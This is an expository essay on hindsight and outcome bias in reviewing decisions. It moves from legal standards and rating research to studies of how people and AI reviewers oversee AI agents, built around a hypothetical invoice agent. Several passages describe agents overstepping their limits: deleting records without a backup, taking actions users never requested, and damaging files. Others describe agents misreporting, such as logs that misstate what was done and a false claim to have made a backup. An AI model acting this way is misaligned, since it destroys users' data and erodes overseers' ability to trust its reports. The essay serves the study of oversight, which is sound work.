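Some areas of law go beyond instructions to ignore the outcome by limiting which questions a judge may ask about the decision. Under the **business judgment rule** in US company law, for example, a court will not second-guess directors' decisions if they acted in good faith, followed a rational process and considered the important information reasonably available to them. The judge has to ignore the company's losses and, for the most part, whether she would have made the same choice.

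Courts applied this rule when shareholders of the bank Citigroup sued its directors over losses on subprime mortgages. Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, quotes the Delaware court's refusal to conduct "hindsight evaluations of decisions at the heart of the business judgment of directors". One claim survived the directors' motion to dismiss. It concerned a $68 million severance package for the departing chief executive, and the question was whether the exchange was absurdly one-sided when the directors agreed to it, which a judge can consider without knowing what happened next.

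Critics usually complain that the rule protects bad directors as well as unlucky ones. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, in *In re Citigroup* (2009), concluded that the ruling recognised a duty to oversee business risk but made it extraordinarily difficult for shareholders to win a case on that basis. The criticism is fair, because the rule removes hindsight but also defers to the directors, so a decision that looked foolish at the time can survive if the process was adequate. A similar rule for AI agents would favour an agent whose log was full of careful-looking checks, even if deleting the records was a bad idea.

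The standard for judging **police use of force** comes from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case (text on FindLaw). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue, hurried out and got back into the car. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and stopped them. Other officers handcuffed Graham and threw him into a police car. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries. The police released him after Connor learned that nothing had happened at the shop.

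The Court held that a judge must view the force as a reasonable officer at the scene would have seen it, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", and must disregard the officer's motives. So a judge in Graham's case should ignore the later report that he had done nothing wrong at the shop, but should consider what his friend told Connor during the stop, that Graham was having a sugar reaction. The Court did not decide whether the force was reasonable and sent the case back for the lower court to apply the new standard.

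Police officers, like company directors, are allowed some latitude. *The "No 20/20 Hindsight" Rule*, a page by the US federal police training body FLETC, explains that an officer only needs to have chosen an option within the range of reasonableness, even if hindsight shows that another would have been better.

Reviewers who judge a decision as it looked at the time must also decide how far back to look. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the death of Ashtian Barnes, whom an officer had stopped over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, the officer jumped onto the doorsill, and two seconds later he fired into the car. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds, during which he could reasonably have feared for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as "chronological blinders" and held that the inquiry has no time limit. Earlier events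 can make the officer's choice look better or worse, as long as he knew about them.

The justices did not decide whether creating the danger himself, for instance by jumping onto a moving car, should count against an officer. Four of them joined a separate opinion that, according to *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), warned courts against using hindsight to second-guess decisions made under pressure.

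A reviewer of AI agents could use the same cut-off. When judging the deletion at step 7 of the invoice run, she would ignore the supplier's later complaint but consider everything the agent had read since step 1. She would also have to settle the question the Court left open, because an agent can create its own emergency, for example by leaving a deletion until minutes before the month closes.

Critics say the police standard has let too many officers off. *Colorblind Constitutional Torts* (2023) argues that *Graham* led federal courts toward minimal police accountability, partly by pushing race out of their review of these cases. Soghomonian (2024), in *Rethinking Hindsight*, puts more of the blame on how courts have read the decision, and wants all of them to adopt the broader reading used in two federal appeals circuits. Neither argument requires a judge to use hindsight, since a court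 could ignore everything the officer learned later and still be much stricter about what he knew at the time.

There is also a case for showing reviewers some outcomes. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that outcomes can be real evidence of how likely an accident was or how well someone decided, and that courts handle this evidence haphazardly. Bayes' rule supports the first claim whenever the record is incomplete. But the flood experiment shows that people who hear about the accident may give it far more weight than it deserves.

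### Risky choices that happen to end well

Reviews usually start because something went wrong. As Plaum and colleagues point out, hospitals that investigate only bad outcomes miss poor care that ends well. But even a reviewer who looks at such a case may not see that the care was poor.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near-misses, meaning events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They asked students, and also NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. NASA staff, who work on dangerous missions, might have known better. (Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, foam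 had broken off during at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster, according to *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies*, on the science site Hayadan.)

In further studies, people who had information about near-misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This seemed to count against another explanation they considered, that the choices were rational because a system that keeps surviving may well be safer than it looked. If reviewers respond the same way, asking one to estimate the probability of failure might not reveal that she has become complacent.

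Near-misses don't have to be dramatic. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, describe a more common kind, the small failures in everyday business that cause no immediate harm and that people rarely remark on. A shortcut by an AI agent can easily be one of these. Suppose that the invoice agent skips the backup in every run, and that this has a 1% chance of causing harm each time, independently of the other runs. The probability that 50 reviewed runs all look harmless is

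0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

So a reviewer who judges only by results will more likely than not see a perfect record. She would need to review 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful result. An office that used the agent for 1,000 runs should expect about ten harmful results.

The clean record is still some evidence that the shortcut is safe. If she initially thought the shortcut was equally likely to be completely safe or to have this 1% risk, 50 harmless runs should lower her probability that it is risky from 50% to about 38%. That is a reason to worry slightly less, but not to let the agent delete records without asking.

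The record can be even weaker evidence when the runs resemble each other. Suppose 1 ledger in 100 contains genuine invoices that look like duplicates, and the shortcut always does harm on those ledgers and never on others. If all 50 runs used the same ledger, the chance of seeing no harm is 99%, and a reviewer learns little more about other offices from the 50 runs than from a single run. But a reviewer who checks the log for a backup can find the shortcut in the first run.

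## Verdicts given after a delay: job ratings and a game with AI advisers

A late review can go wrong even if the reviewer never hears how things turned out, because she may have forgotten part of what she saw. She may also have only one result by which to judge a long series of actions, such as a month-end balance that reflects all 12 steps of the invoice run. A complete log makes up for what she has forgotten, but it doesn't show which action caused the result.

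Most of the research on forgetting comes from studies of job ratings, in which people judge other people.

### How researchers measure accuracy and halo

To find out whether delay makes a rating worse, researchers need a correct rating to compare it with. Usually they film people doing a job, often from a script, and have experts study the tapes and rate each person on several qualities. The average expert rating serves as the true score. Participants then watch the tapes and give their own ratings, either immediately or after a delay.

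The simplest measure of accuracy is the average squared distance between the ratings and the true scores. The psychologist Lee Cronbach showed in 1955 that this distance has four parts:

| Part | What the rater gets right when this error is small |
|---|---|
| Elevation | How good the group is on average |
| Differential elevation | Who did better overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which qualities are strong or weak across the group |
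| Differential accuracy | Who is good at what |

A rater can be too harsh on everyone, for example, and still put them in the right order.

Halo is the tendency for ratings of separate qualities to move together, as when a student who likes a lecturer gives her high marks for preparation, clarity and delivery. Researchers measure it by how strongly the ratings correlate. Some of the correlation is real, because well-prepared lecturers are often clear too. Halo is an error only when the ratings correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do.

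So a more uniform rating can be more accurate. Suppose experts would give an agent 4 out of 5 for matching invoices, 4 for protecting records and 3 for reporting. One reviewer rates it immediately and gives 5, 2 and 3, an average squared error of 1.67. Another waits, remembers only that the agent was quite good, and gives 4, 4 and 4, an error of 0.33. But if the experts' scores were 5, 1 and 4, as they might be for an agent that deletes records without a backup, the second reviewer's error would be 3.33, and she would have missed the agent's most serious fault.

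### Does waiting make ratings less accurate?

Heneman and Wexley (1983) had 180 business students rate a production supervisor they had watched on videotape, after delays of up to three weeks. Ratings were less accurate after longer delays, and also when students had seen only 60% or 20% of the important incidents in the supervisor's work. Rush, Phillips and Lord (1981) also found a loss of accuracy after only 48 hours, when 144 students tried to recall what the leader of a problem-solving group had done.

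In *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations*, Murphy and Balzer (1986) found that ratings made from memory a day later were more accurate than immediate ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Two groups of undergraduates (46 and 36 people) each watched four taped lectures, then rated half of them immediately and the other half the next day. The next-day ratings had more halo, but they were better mainly in stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. Murphy and Balzer suggest that the raters had forgotten irrelevant details and were relying on a general impression, which kept more of the useful information.

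That explanation is plausible for short lectures. Experts' ratings of different qualities of the lectures in this series were highly correlated, so a general impression predicted any single quality well. Such an impression would be a poor guide to an agent that is competent at everything except making backups. A day is also much shorter than three weeks, and Heneman and Wexley measured the total distance from the true scores, so both results can be right.

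Whether the observer intends to give a rating also matters. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy*, Murphy, Philbin and Adams (1989) had 182 people watch lectures either to appraise the lecturer or to learn the material, then rate the lecturer immediately or after one, three or seven days. Purpose and delay both affected the ratings' accuracy, and the effect of each depended on the other.

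Delay can also let later events colour the memory of earlier ones. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people watched an average lecture followed by either two good lectures or two poor ones. Among those who rated the lectures after a delay, people who had seen the good lectures rated the average one higher than people who had seen the poor ones. This is not outcome bias, because the later lectures were not consequences of the first. A clerk who reviews September's invoice run in December could make the same mistake because the October and November runs went well, even without hearing of any complaint.

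### Surgeons who rate trainees late

*The Measured Effect of Delay in Completing Operative Performance Ratings* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 895 ratings that 19 senior surgeons gave trainees after operations. Only 13% of the ratings came within a day, and a quarter took more than two weeks. For comparison, another 17 surgeons, who were there only to observe and rate, gave 45 ratings immediately.

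| Time before rating | Same score on every item | No written comments |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, by dedicated observers | 2% | Not reported |
| Within 1 day | 42% | 46% |
| 2 to 3 days | 41% | 45% |
| 4 to 14 days | 62% | 49% |
| More than 14 days | 87% | 70% |

The late comments were also vaguer. Among ratings made after two weeks, 47% of the comments were purely general, compared with 5% among ratings made within three days.

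The jump from 2% to 42% probably has little to do with forgetting, because the dedicated observers had no patient to look after and knew that rating was their whole job. The increase after the third day is better evidence that forgetting matters, but a surgeon who takes three weeks to fill in a form may be a careless rater anyway. Williams and colleagues also had no true scores to compare the ratings with, so some trainees may have deserved the same mark throughout.

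*The timely completion of objective assessment tools for evaluation of technical skills* (2012) comes closer to testing accuracy. It covers 468 evaluations of ear, nose and throat trainees and checks whether more advanced trainees got higher scores. In evaluations completed within six days, they did for all four operations studied, but in later ones the difference was statistically significant only for tonsillectomy. That looks worse for delayed ratings than Murphy and Balzer's result, although splitting the evaluations by delay leaves fewer in each group, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

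Some hospitals now limit the delay. *When the first try fails* describes a smartphone app for rating surgical trainees in which an assessment expires 72 hours after the operation.

### What a diary or a complete log can fix

One remedy for forgetting is to take notes. In *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels*, Cisneros (1996) divided 72 students on a college course into three groups. One group kept a daily diary with one good and one bad example of the professor's teaching, another rated his teaching every week, and the third rated only the textbook. At the end of the course, the diary keepers rated the professor highest and the textbook group rated him lowest.

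Cisneros had chosen a professor known to be excellent, so the diaries may have made the ratings more accurate, but they may also have made the students more lenient. We can't tell without expert scores, and the experiment would have been more informative with a mediocre professor.

Notes are also more reliable when written promptly. *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* reports that when operating-room staff recorded events by hand as they happened, the error rate was 1.3%, but after a delay of 1 to 10 minutes it was about 27%. Busy moments may cause both delays and mistakes, so the delay itself probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

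An agent's log avoids this problem if software writes each entry as the action happens. Three weeks later, a reviewer can still find the deletion at step 7 and see that there was no backup. But the reviewer chooses which entries to read, and may give some facts too much weight even with all of them in view.

Reb and Cropanzano (2007), in *Evaluating Dynamic Performance*, tested this by asking 64 business students to rate the past performance of imaginary salespeople. The students had all 26 weekly sales figures for each salesperson on a page, so they didn't have to remember them. On a scale from −100 to 100, salespeople whose sales improved received an average rating of 25 and those whose sales declined received −17, although both groups of salespeople had the same average sales.

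The students' ratings should not have reflected potential, since they recommended promotions separately. Average sales still affected the ratings much more than the trend did. In some cases, however, an improving salesperson was rated as highly as a declining one who had sold $46,800 more over the half-year.

The format also affected the gap between improving and declining salespeople, which was about 51 points when students saw a graph and 33 when they saw a table. Students who saw the table also gave more weight to differences in average sales. If the same holds for logs, a run with mistakes near the start will get a better verdict than one with the same mistakes near the end.

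One fix may be to calculate the figure that the reviewer is supposed to judge. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, studied why American voters respond mainly to the economy in election years. The voters meant to judge presidents on growth over the whole term, but the final year came to mind more easily. When Healy and Lenz gave people the figure for the whole term, the extra weight on the final year disappeared. The equivalent for the invoice agent might be a count of every record it deleted without a backup, placed above its closing summary. (Nobody in these studies was reviewing an agent, so this would need testing.)

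### One result for many actions

Even with perfect memory and fair weighting, a reviewer who had only the final result would have to work out how much each action contributed to it. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Take a game with seven decisions and one final score. In the simplest case each decision adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

score = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₇.

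One game gives the player one equation with seven unknowns. She would need at least seven games, with suitably different choices, to solve for all of them. The effects of real decisions are harder to separate because the decisions affect each other and luck affects the score.

More data helps only if the actions vary. If the invoice agent never makes a backup, the month-end balances can't show how much a backup would have helped, however many there are. And if it makes backups only when it also checks invoices with extra care, the balances can't show how much each helped.

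The cleanest solution is to go back to the moment before an action, change only that action, and let the run continue. Repeating this several times and comparing the average results shows what the action was worth from that point on. Engineers can do this in a game or on a test copy of the ledger, but an office can't rerun its October accounts. A cruder method is to give every step the final verdict on the run. If the run failed because of step 7, this also marks down the other 11 steps, including the careful reading in steps 2 and 3. Some of these errors cancel out over many varied runs. (Engineers can also have an AI judge score each step separately.)

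### A naval game with two AI advisers

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people handle this problem when they take advice from AI systems. They analysed data from 26 video game players aged 18 to 39. After two practice rounds, each person played six rounds of a naval battle game.

The player commands five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, an adviser called DefenseAI recommends how many to send to protect the player's carrier, and another, OffenseAI, how many to send against the enemy's. The player then has 30 seconds to decide. An aircraft flies for at most two minutes and can't be launched again, so a player who sends all five early has none left for later attacks. The final score is the damage done to the enemy carrier minus the damage done to the player's. If the score is negative, the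 player sees a zero.

Neither adviser was very good. DefenseAI tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but the highest scores came with sending them later and a few at a time. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, but according to Parakh and Feigh, the timing of the attack affected the score much less than the timing of the defence. A player who lost after following both advisers should therefore have stopped following DefenseAI first.

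Parakh and Feigh labeled the strategy in each game by how the player divided the aircraft and when she launched them, then compared the label with that of her next game. They called a game bad if the player saw a zero and good if she saw at least 1. After bad games, players who had attacked heavily or used DefenseAI's timing often changed strategy, while those who had mostly defended tended to keep theirs. After good games, the heavy attackers and those who had used DefenseAI's timing usually changed less.

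Large losses also made players more cautious. After scores of −4 or below, they moved further towards defence than after scores of 4 or above (p = 0.043). With cut-offs of −1 and 1, the difference was not significant (p = 0.135).

The main finding is that many players who kept the same defensive strategy after a bad game attacked later in the next one, which meant overriding OffenseAI, but did not change the timing of their defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that these players blamed the wrong adviser. They suggest that players felt they had lost because they had too little defence, so they held aircraft back for later.

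### Was the blame misplaced?

To say that players misplaced the blame, Parakh and Feigh had to know what the players should have changed. The strategy Parakh and Feigh treat as best is the one that scored highest in these games, and they have no proof that it is optimal. They also compared players' choices with a sequence of recommendations from runs without a human player, and counted departures from the expected pattern of following or overriding the advice as errors. But once a player departs from that sequence, the battle changes and so does the advice. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that some players never faced the choices they were judged against.

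A bigger problem is that Parakh and Feigh's regressions, which were meant to test whether players changed strategy more often after bad games, measured how often early attacks went with bad games, whatever the player did next. The published coefficients show this. For players who kept the same defence, the coefficient for an early attack in a bad game is 1.7047, and e^1.7047 is 5.5. A number of switches can't be 5.5, so this must be the average of the number of cases in which players changed their timing and the number in which they kept it. The standard error implies 11 cases in all, as expected if two counts average 5.5.

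The same arithmetic gives the other counts, and those for the attack reproduce the published test statistic of 9.18. Each case is a game that the player followed with another:

| Timing in that game | Bad | Good | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence immediate and all at once | 26 | 19 | 42% |
| Defence mixed | 6 | 21 | 78% |
| Defence late and gradual | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Attack early | 11 | 4 | 27% |
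| Attack late | 2 | 10 | 83% |

The defence rows cover players who divided their aircraft fairly evenly, and the attack rows cover only those who then kept the same defence. In these figures, attacking late was associated with good games at least as strongly as better-timed defence was. Players who responded to a loss by attacking later may have been adjusting sensibly.

The counts don't prove that either, because those who attacked late may have been better players or had easier games, and a narrow win counts the same as a large one. But they make it hard to believe that the timing of the attack didn't matter. The late, gradual defence that players supposedly should have adopted also appears only three times.

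Even if the players corrected the wrong thing, the delay may not have been the cause. No comparison group received feedback after each decision, and all players could see both sides' scores during the game. The difficulty also changed between games, and the advisers were poorly trained in the easy games, so players could have changed their strategy in response to new conditions.

A change in behaviour also doesn't show whom a player blamed, because both advisers drew on the same five aircraft. A player who thought that DefenseAI had left her carrier exposed might well have delayed her attack to keep more aircraft for defence, and Parakh and Feigh would have counted this as blaming OffenseAI. After every game, they asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they have not yet analysed the answers.

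## Checking an agent during its run or at the end: two sets of user studies

A reviewer who checks an agent partway through its run has fewer actions to judge at once, and the agent can fix a mistake before building on it. But each check takes the reviewer's time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated where to place checks to minimize the total time, then tested the result on people supervising AI agents. Participants in all the studies below judged an AI agent's work, so this evidence is closer to the invoice clerk's situation than the research on surgeons and jurors is.

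### How people check a finished run

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking video game. In four of the tasks, participants checked the work only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked this, but checking every step didn't appeal much either, and one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" of that option.

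Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same four stages:

- Confirmation: the user compares the final screen with what she expected.
- Diagnosis: if something is wrong, she goes back to the beginning and inspects the steps one by one until she finds the first mistake.
- Correction: she tells the agent how to fix it.
- Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

There were exceptions. Two people who knew the video game well jumped straight to the key moments, and in two of the invoice trials the user fixed the spreadsheet by hand.

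The agents' logs could also mislead people during diagnosis. The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In one trip booking, the log listed a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th.

### When an extra check saves time

Suppose an agent has two steps left, and each goes right with probability p. The user needs c seconds for a check and d seconds to inspect one step during diagnosis, and the agent needs r seconds to redo a step. The user will check at the end in any case and must decide whether to check after step 1 as well.

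If step 1 went right, the extra check costs her c seconds. If it went wrong, the check stops the agent before it wastes time on step 2, which saves r seconds. There is also a small saving when step 1 went right and step 2 goes wrong, because she has already checked step 1 and doesn't have to inspect it again. The extra check therefore saves time on average when

(1 − p) × r + p × (1 − p) × d > p × c.

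For image editing, Zhou and colleagues used p = 0.91, c = 10, d = 3 and r = 10. The left side is about 1.1 seconds and the right side is 9.1, so the extra check isn't worth doing. If the agent needed two minutes to redo a step, the left side would be about 11 seconds and the check would be worth doing.

Longer runs have many possible schedules, so the model works backwards from the end. Let V(i) be the expected time still needed once the user has verified everything up to step i. If she makes her next check after step j, that time is

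T(i, j) = c + p^(j − i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i) × d + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first mistake could occur. The check itself takes c seconds. If all the steps are right, the user carries on from step j. If the first mistake is at step m, she inspects the steps up to m, the agent redoes everything from m to j, and she carries on with step m − 1 as the last verified step. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks, and it is zero when she has verified the last step. (If step i + 1 is wrong, she is back where she started, so V(i) appears on both sides of the equation and one has to solve for it.) The formula leaves out the time she spends explaining the correction, because this is the same under every schedule.

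Applied to the 12-step image-editing task in the main study, the formula gives these expected times for checking, diagnosis and redoing:

| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 116 seconds |
| After steps 4, 8 and 12 | 78 seconds |
| After every step | 147 seconds |

The schedule in the middle row is the best one, and the model recalculates it after each mistake. Checking every step is even slower than checking only at the end. With these timings, a check partway through starts to save time once a task has six steps.

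The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a 16-step version of the task, Zhou and colleagues found that the model's best schedule has a check after nearly every step when each step has a 70% chance of going right, but only one check, at the end, when that chance is 99%.

That last result is a concern for anyone whose agent can delete things, because in the model only time counts and the agent can redo whatever went wrong. An invoice agent that is 99% reliable could delete records at step 7 and go unchecked until step 12, even if a mistake would mean losing a genuine invoice. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. For a deletion, the checkpoint would also have to come before the action, whereas the model's checks cover steps the agent has already taken.

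### What the 48-person study measured

In the main study, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that went shopping online, edited images and played the cooking game. Each person did every task in two versions, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Both versions contained a mistake at the same point. (Each participant also had one run without a mistake, so that they wouldn't always expect one.)

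With the model's checkpoints, the average time for a task fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. The saving depended even more on where the mistake was. People saved about 29% of their time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but they lost 4.5% when it went wrong late. By then, people had found nothing in the earlier checks, and little work was left to redo.

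Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end and 2 had no preference. Only a few found the extra checks disruptive. One reason may be that each check became easier, since the average time per check fell by 38% when people only had to consider the latest steps.

The time saving applies to runs with exactly one mistake. This is a fair test for the agents Zhou and colleagues had in mind, since an image-editing agent with their error rate would need about 1.2 corrections per task on average. Users would gain less from the extra checks with a more reliable agent, and in a run with no mistakes the checks would only add time.

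Zhou and colleagues measured time and preferences, but did not report how accurately people judged the agent's work. Most participants agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, but the study did not compare this impression with the mistakes they caught or missed. The model assumes that a user who checks a step always knows whether it is right. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that the game had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

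A missed mistake could do more damage at a checkpoint than these figures suggest. Once the user has approved a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, and her next diagnosis starts from there. If she wrongly approved step 4, she would later search steps 5 to 8 for a mistake the agent made at step 3.

### When the process looks reasonable

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how often people catch an agent's mistakes. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, can browse the web, run code and work with files.

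In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked the work however they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

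The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants saw the agent's answer but not whether it was right. They could respond "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and the last counted as correct for some tasks.

| How the display summarised the run | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
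| Checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants were worst at spotting wrong answers with the flowchart, the display that most emphasized the agent's process. But each display came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Each percentage for wrong answers is also based on only 23 verdicts.

Participants' written explanations are probably more informative. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

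These participants could not have shown outcome bias, because they never learned how things had turned out. They were like a clerk who reviews the invoice run before any supplier has complained. Withholding the outcome keeps a lucky or unlucky result from swaying the verdict, but the reviewer then has to rely on the process she can see, and a plausible process can also mislead her.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable behind 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should then put the probability of a right answer at

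0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

She started at 50%, so she has learned very little. These percentages are invented, but the aquarium task shows how a sensible plan can lead to a wrong answer. A careful person would also plan to look up the prices, work out the cost of four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. But the agent guessed one of the prices and got it wrong.

Reviewers still need to see the process, in enough detail to tell whether the agent carried out each step properly. Some participants found errors by noticing that a step was missing. One saw that the agent hadn't read a place's reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child, as it should have. People using the checklist also felt cut off from the process, and they went back to the full log more often than people using the other displays.

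Omissions are especially hard to spot. A flowchart of the invoice run would show the agent opening the ledger, matching invoices, deleting duplicates and recalculating the balances. Each step is sensible, but the flowchart would have no box for the backup that the agent never made. A checklist with the line "backup made before deletion" would at least prompt the reviewer to check for one.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

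For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log, so that clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a plain log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could check anything on the web.

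When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the plain log. Hedges' g (a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples) was −0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may have made no difference to speed. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the plain log (g = 0.18).

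Even that small improvement came only from participants rejecting fewer right answers. Based on counts worked out from the published averages, they rejected two with the plain log and none with the new interface, and they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each.

What changed was how sure people were. They rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7:

| Verdict | Plain log | New interface |
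|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

When people missed an error, they were considerably more confident with the new interface than with the plain log (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). With the plain log, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. Low confidence would therefore no longer help an office choose which approvals to double-check. There were just 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, so these averages could easily shift in a larger study.

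Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks marking requirements as completed made people too confident. The researchers placed the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own account of what it had done, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had falsely reported meeting it. The invoice agent's false claim to have made a backup would also have received a tick.

It is unclear whether people catch more mistakes during a run than at the end. Zhou and colleagues varied the timing but did not report accuracy, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared displays only for finished runs. Checks during a run were faster, so a shorter stretch of work might be easier to judge. But it might also look reasonable for the same bad reasons that a full run can, and the reviewer would not yet have a final answer whose strangeness could alert her to a mistake.

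### Approving every action

Permission prompts are the most frequent kind of checkpoint. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them. By August, the rate had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier.

A careful reviewer might also approve nearly everything, so such a rate does not prove that people have stopped looking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI assigned these approvals to a separate AI reviewer for its programming agent, Codex. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. The AI reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%, even though it had rejected about 90% of overeager actions in a synthetic test.

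Anthropic tested whether people were paying attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of habitual approval, although it probably makes people look worse than they are. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and they worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Some of those who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 13.6% is so low that users would have to do far better under more realistic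 conditions to be a dependable safeguard.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean asking for changes, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone. But it does suggest that users engage more when they review the whole job at once than when they approve each step separately. However, someone reviewing a plan can judge only whether it looks reasonable, because the agent hasn't carried out any of it yet.

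Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that fewer prompts led to worse decisions, which suggests that tiredness isn't the whole problem. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve or refuse each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

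The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% among those who judged every action. The rules rarely let these actions through on their own. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead when asked. The two groups' systems differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the gap.

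People who judged every action in Yan's study also did far better than Anthropic's testers. The tasks were very different, but one possible reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study should have been refused. Users who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to keep reading, while real users of a fairly reliable agent may go weeks without seeing one.

Many users eventually turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any program. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as described earlier, so not all of this is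 neglect. Relying on interruptions is reasonable when the user can undo the agent's work, but an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt might show a short command to run a setup script but not the harmful code inside the script. Even a user who reads such a prompt carefully cannot make an informed decision.

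A better prompt would show the clerk what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval screen that restates what the user asked for and spells out the combined effect of the new action and the earlier ones. People using this screen gave fewer unsafe approvals, understood the situation better and decided faster than people who had the same evidence in a log, although the sample was too small to be sure about the approvals. At step 7 of the invoice run, such a screen might show that the agent is about to permanently delete 43 records, that there is no backup, and that nobody has checked whether any of the invoices are genuine.

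## AI judges that see part of a run or all of it

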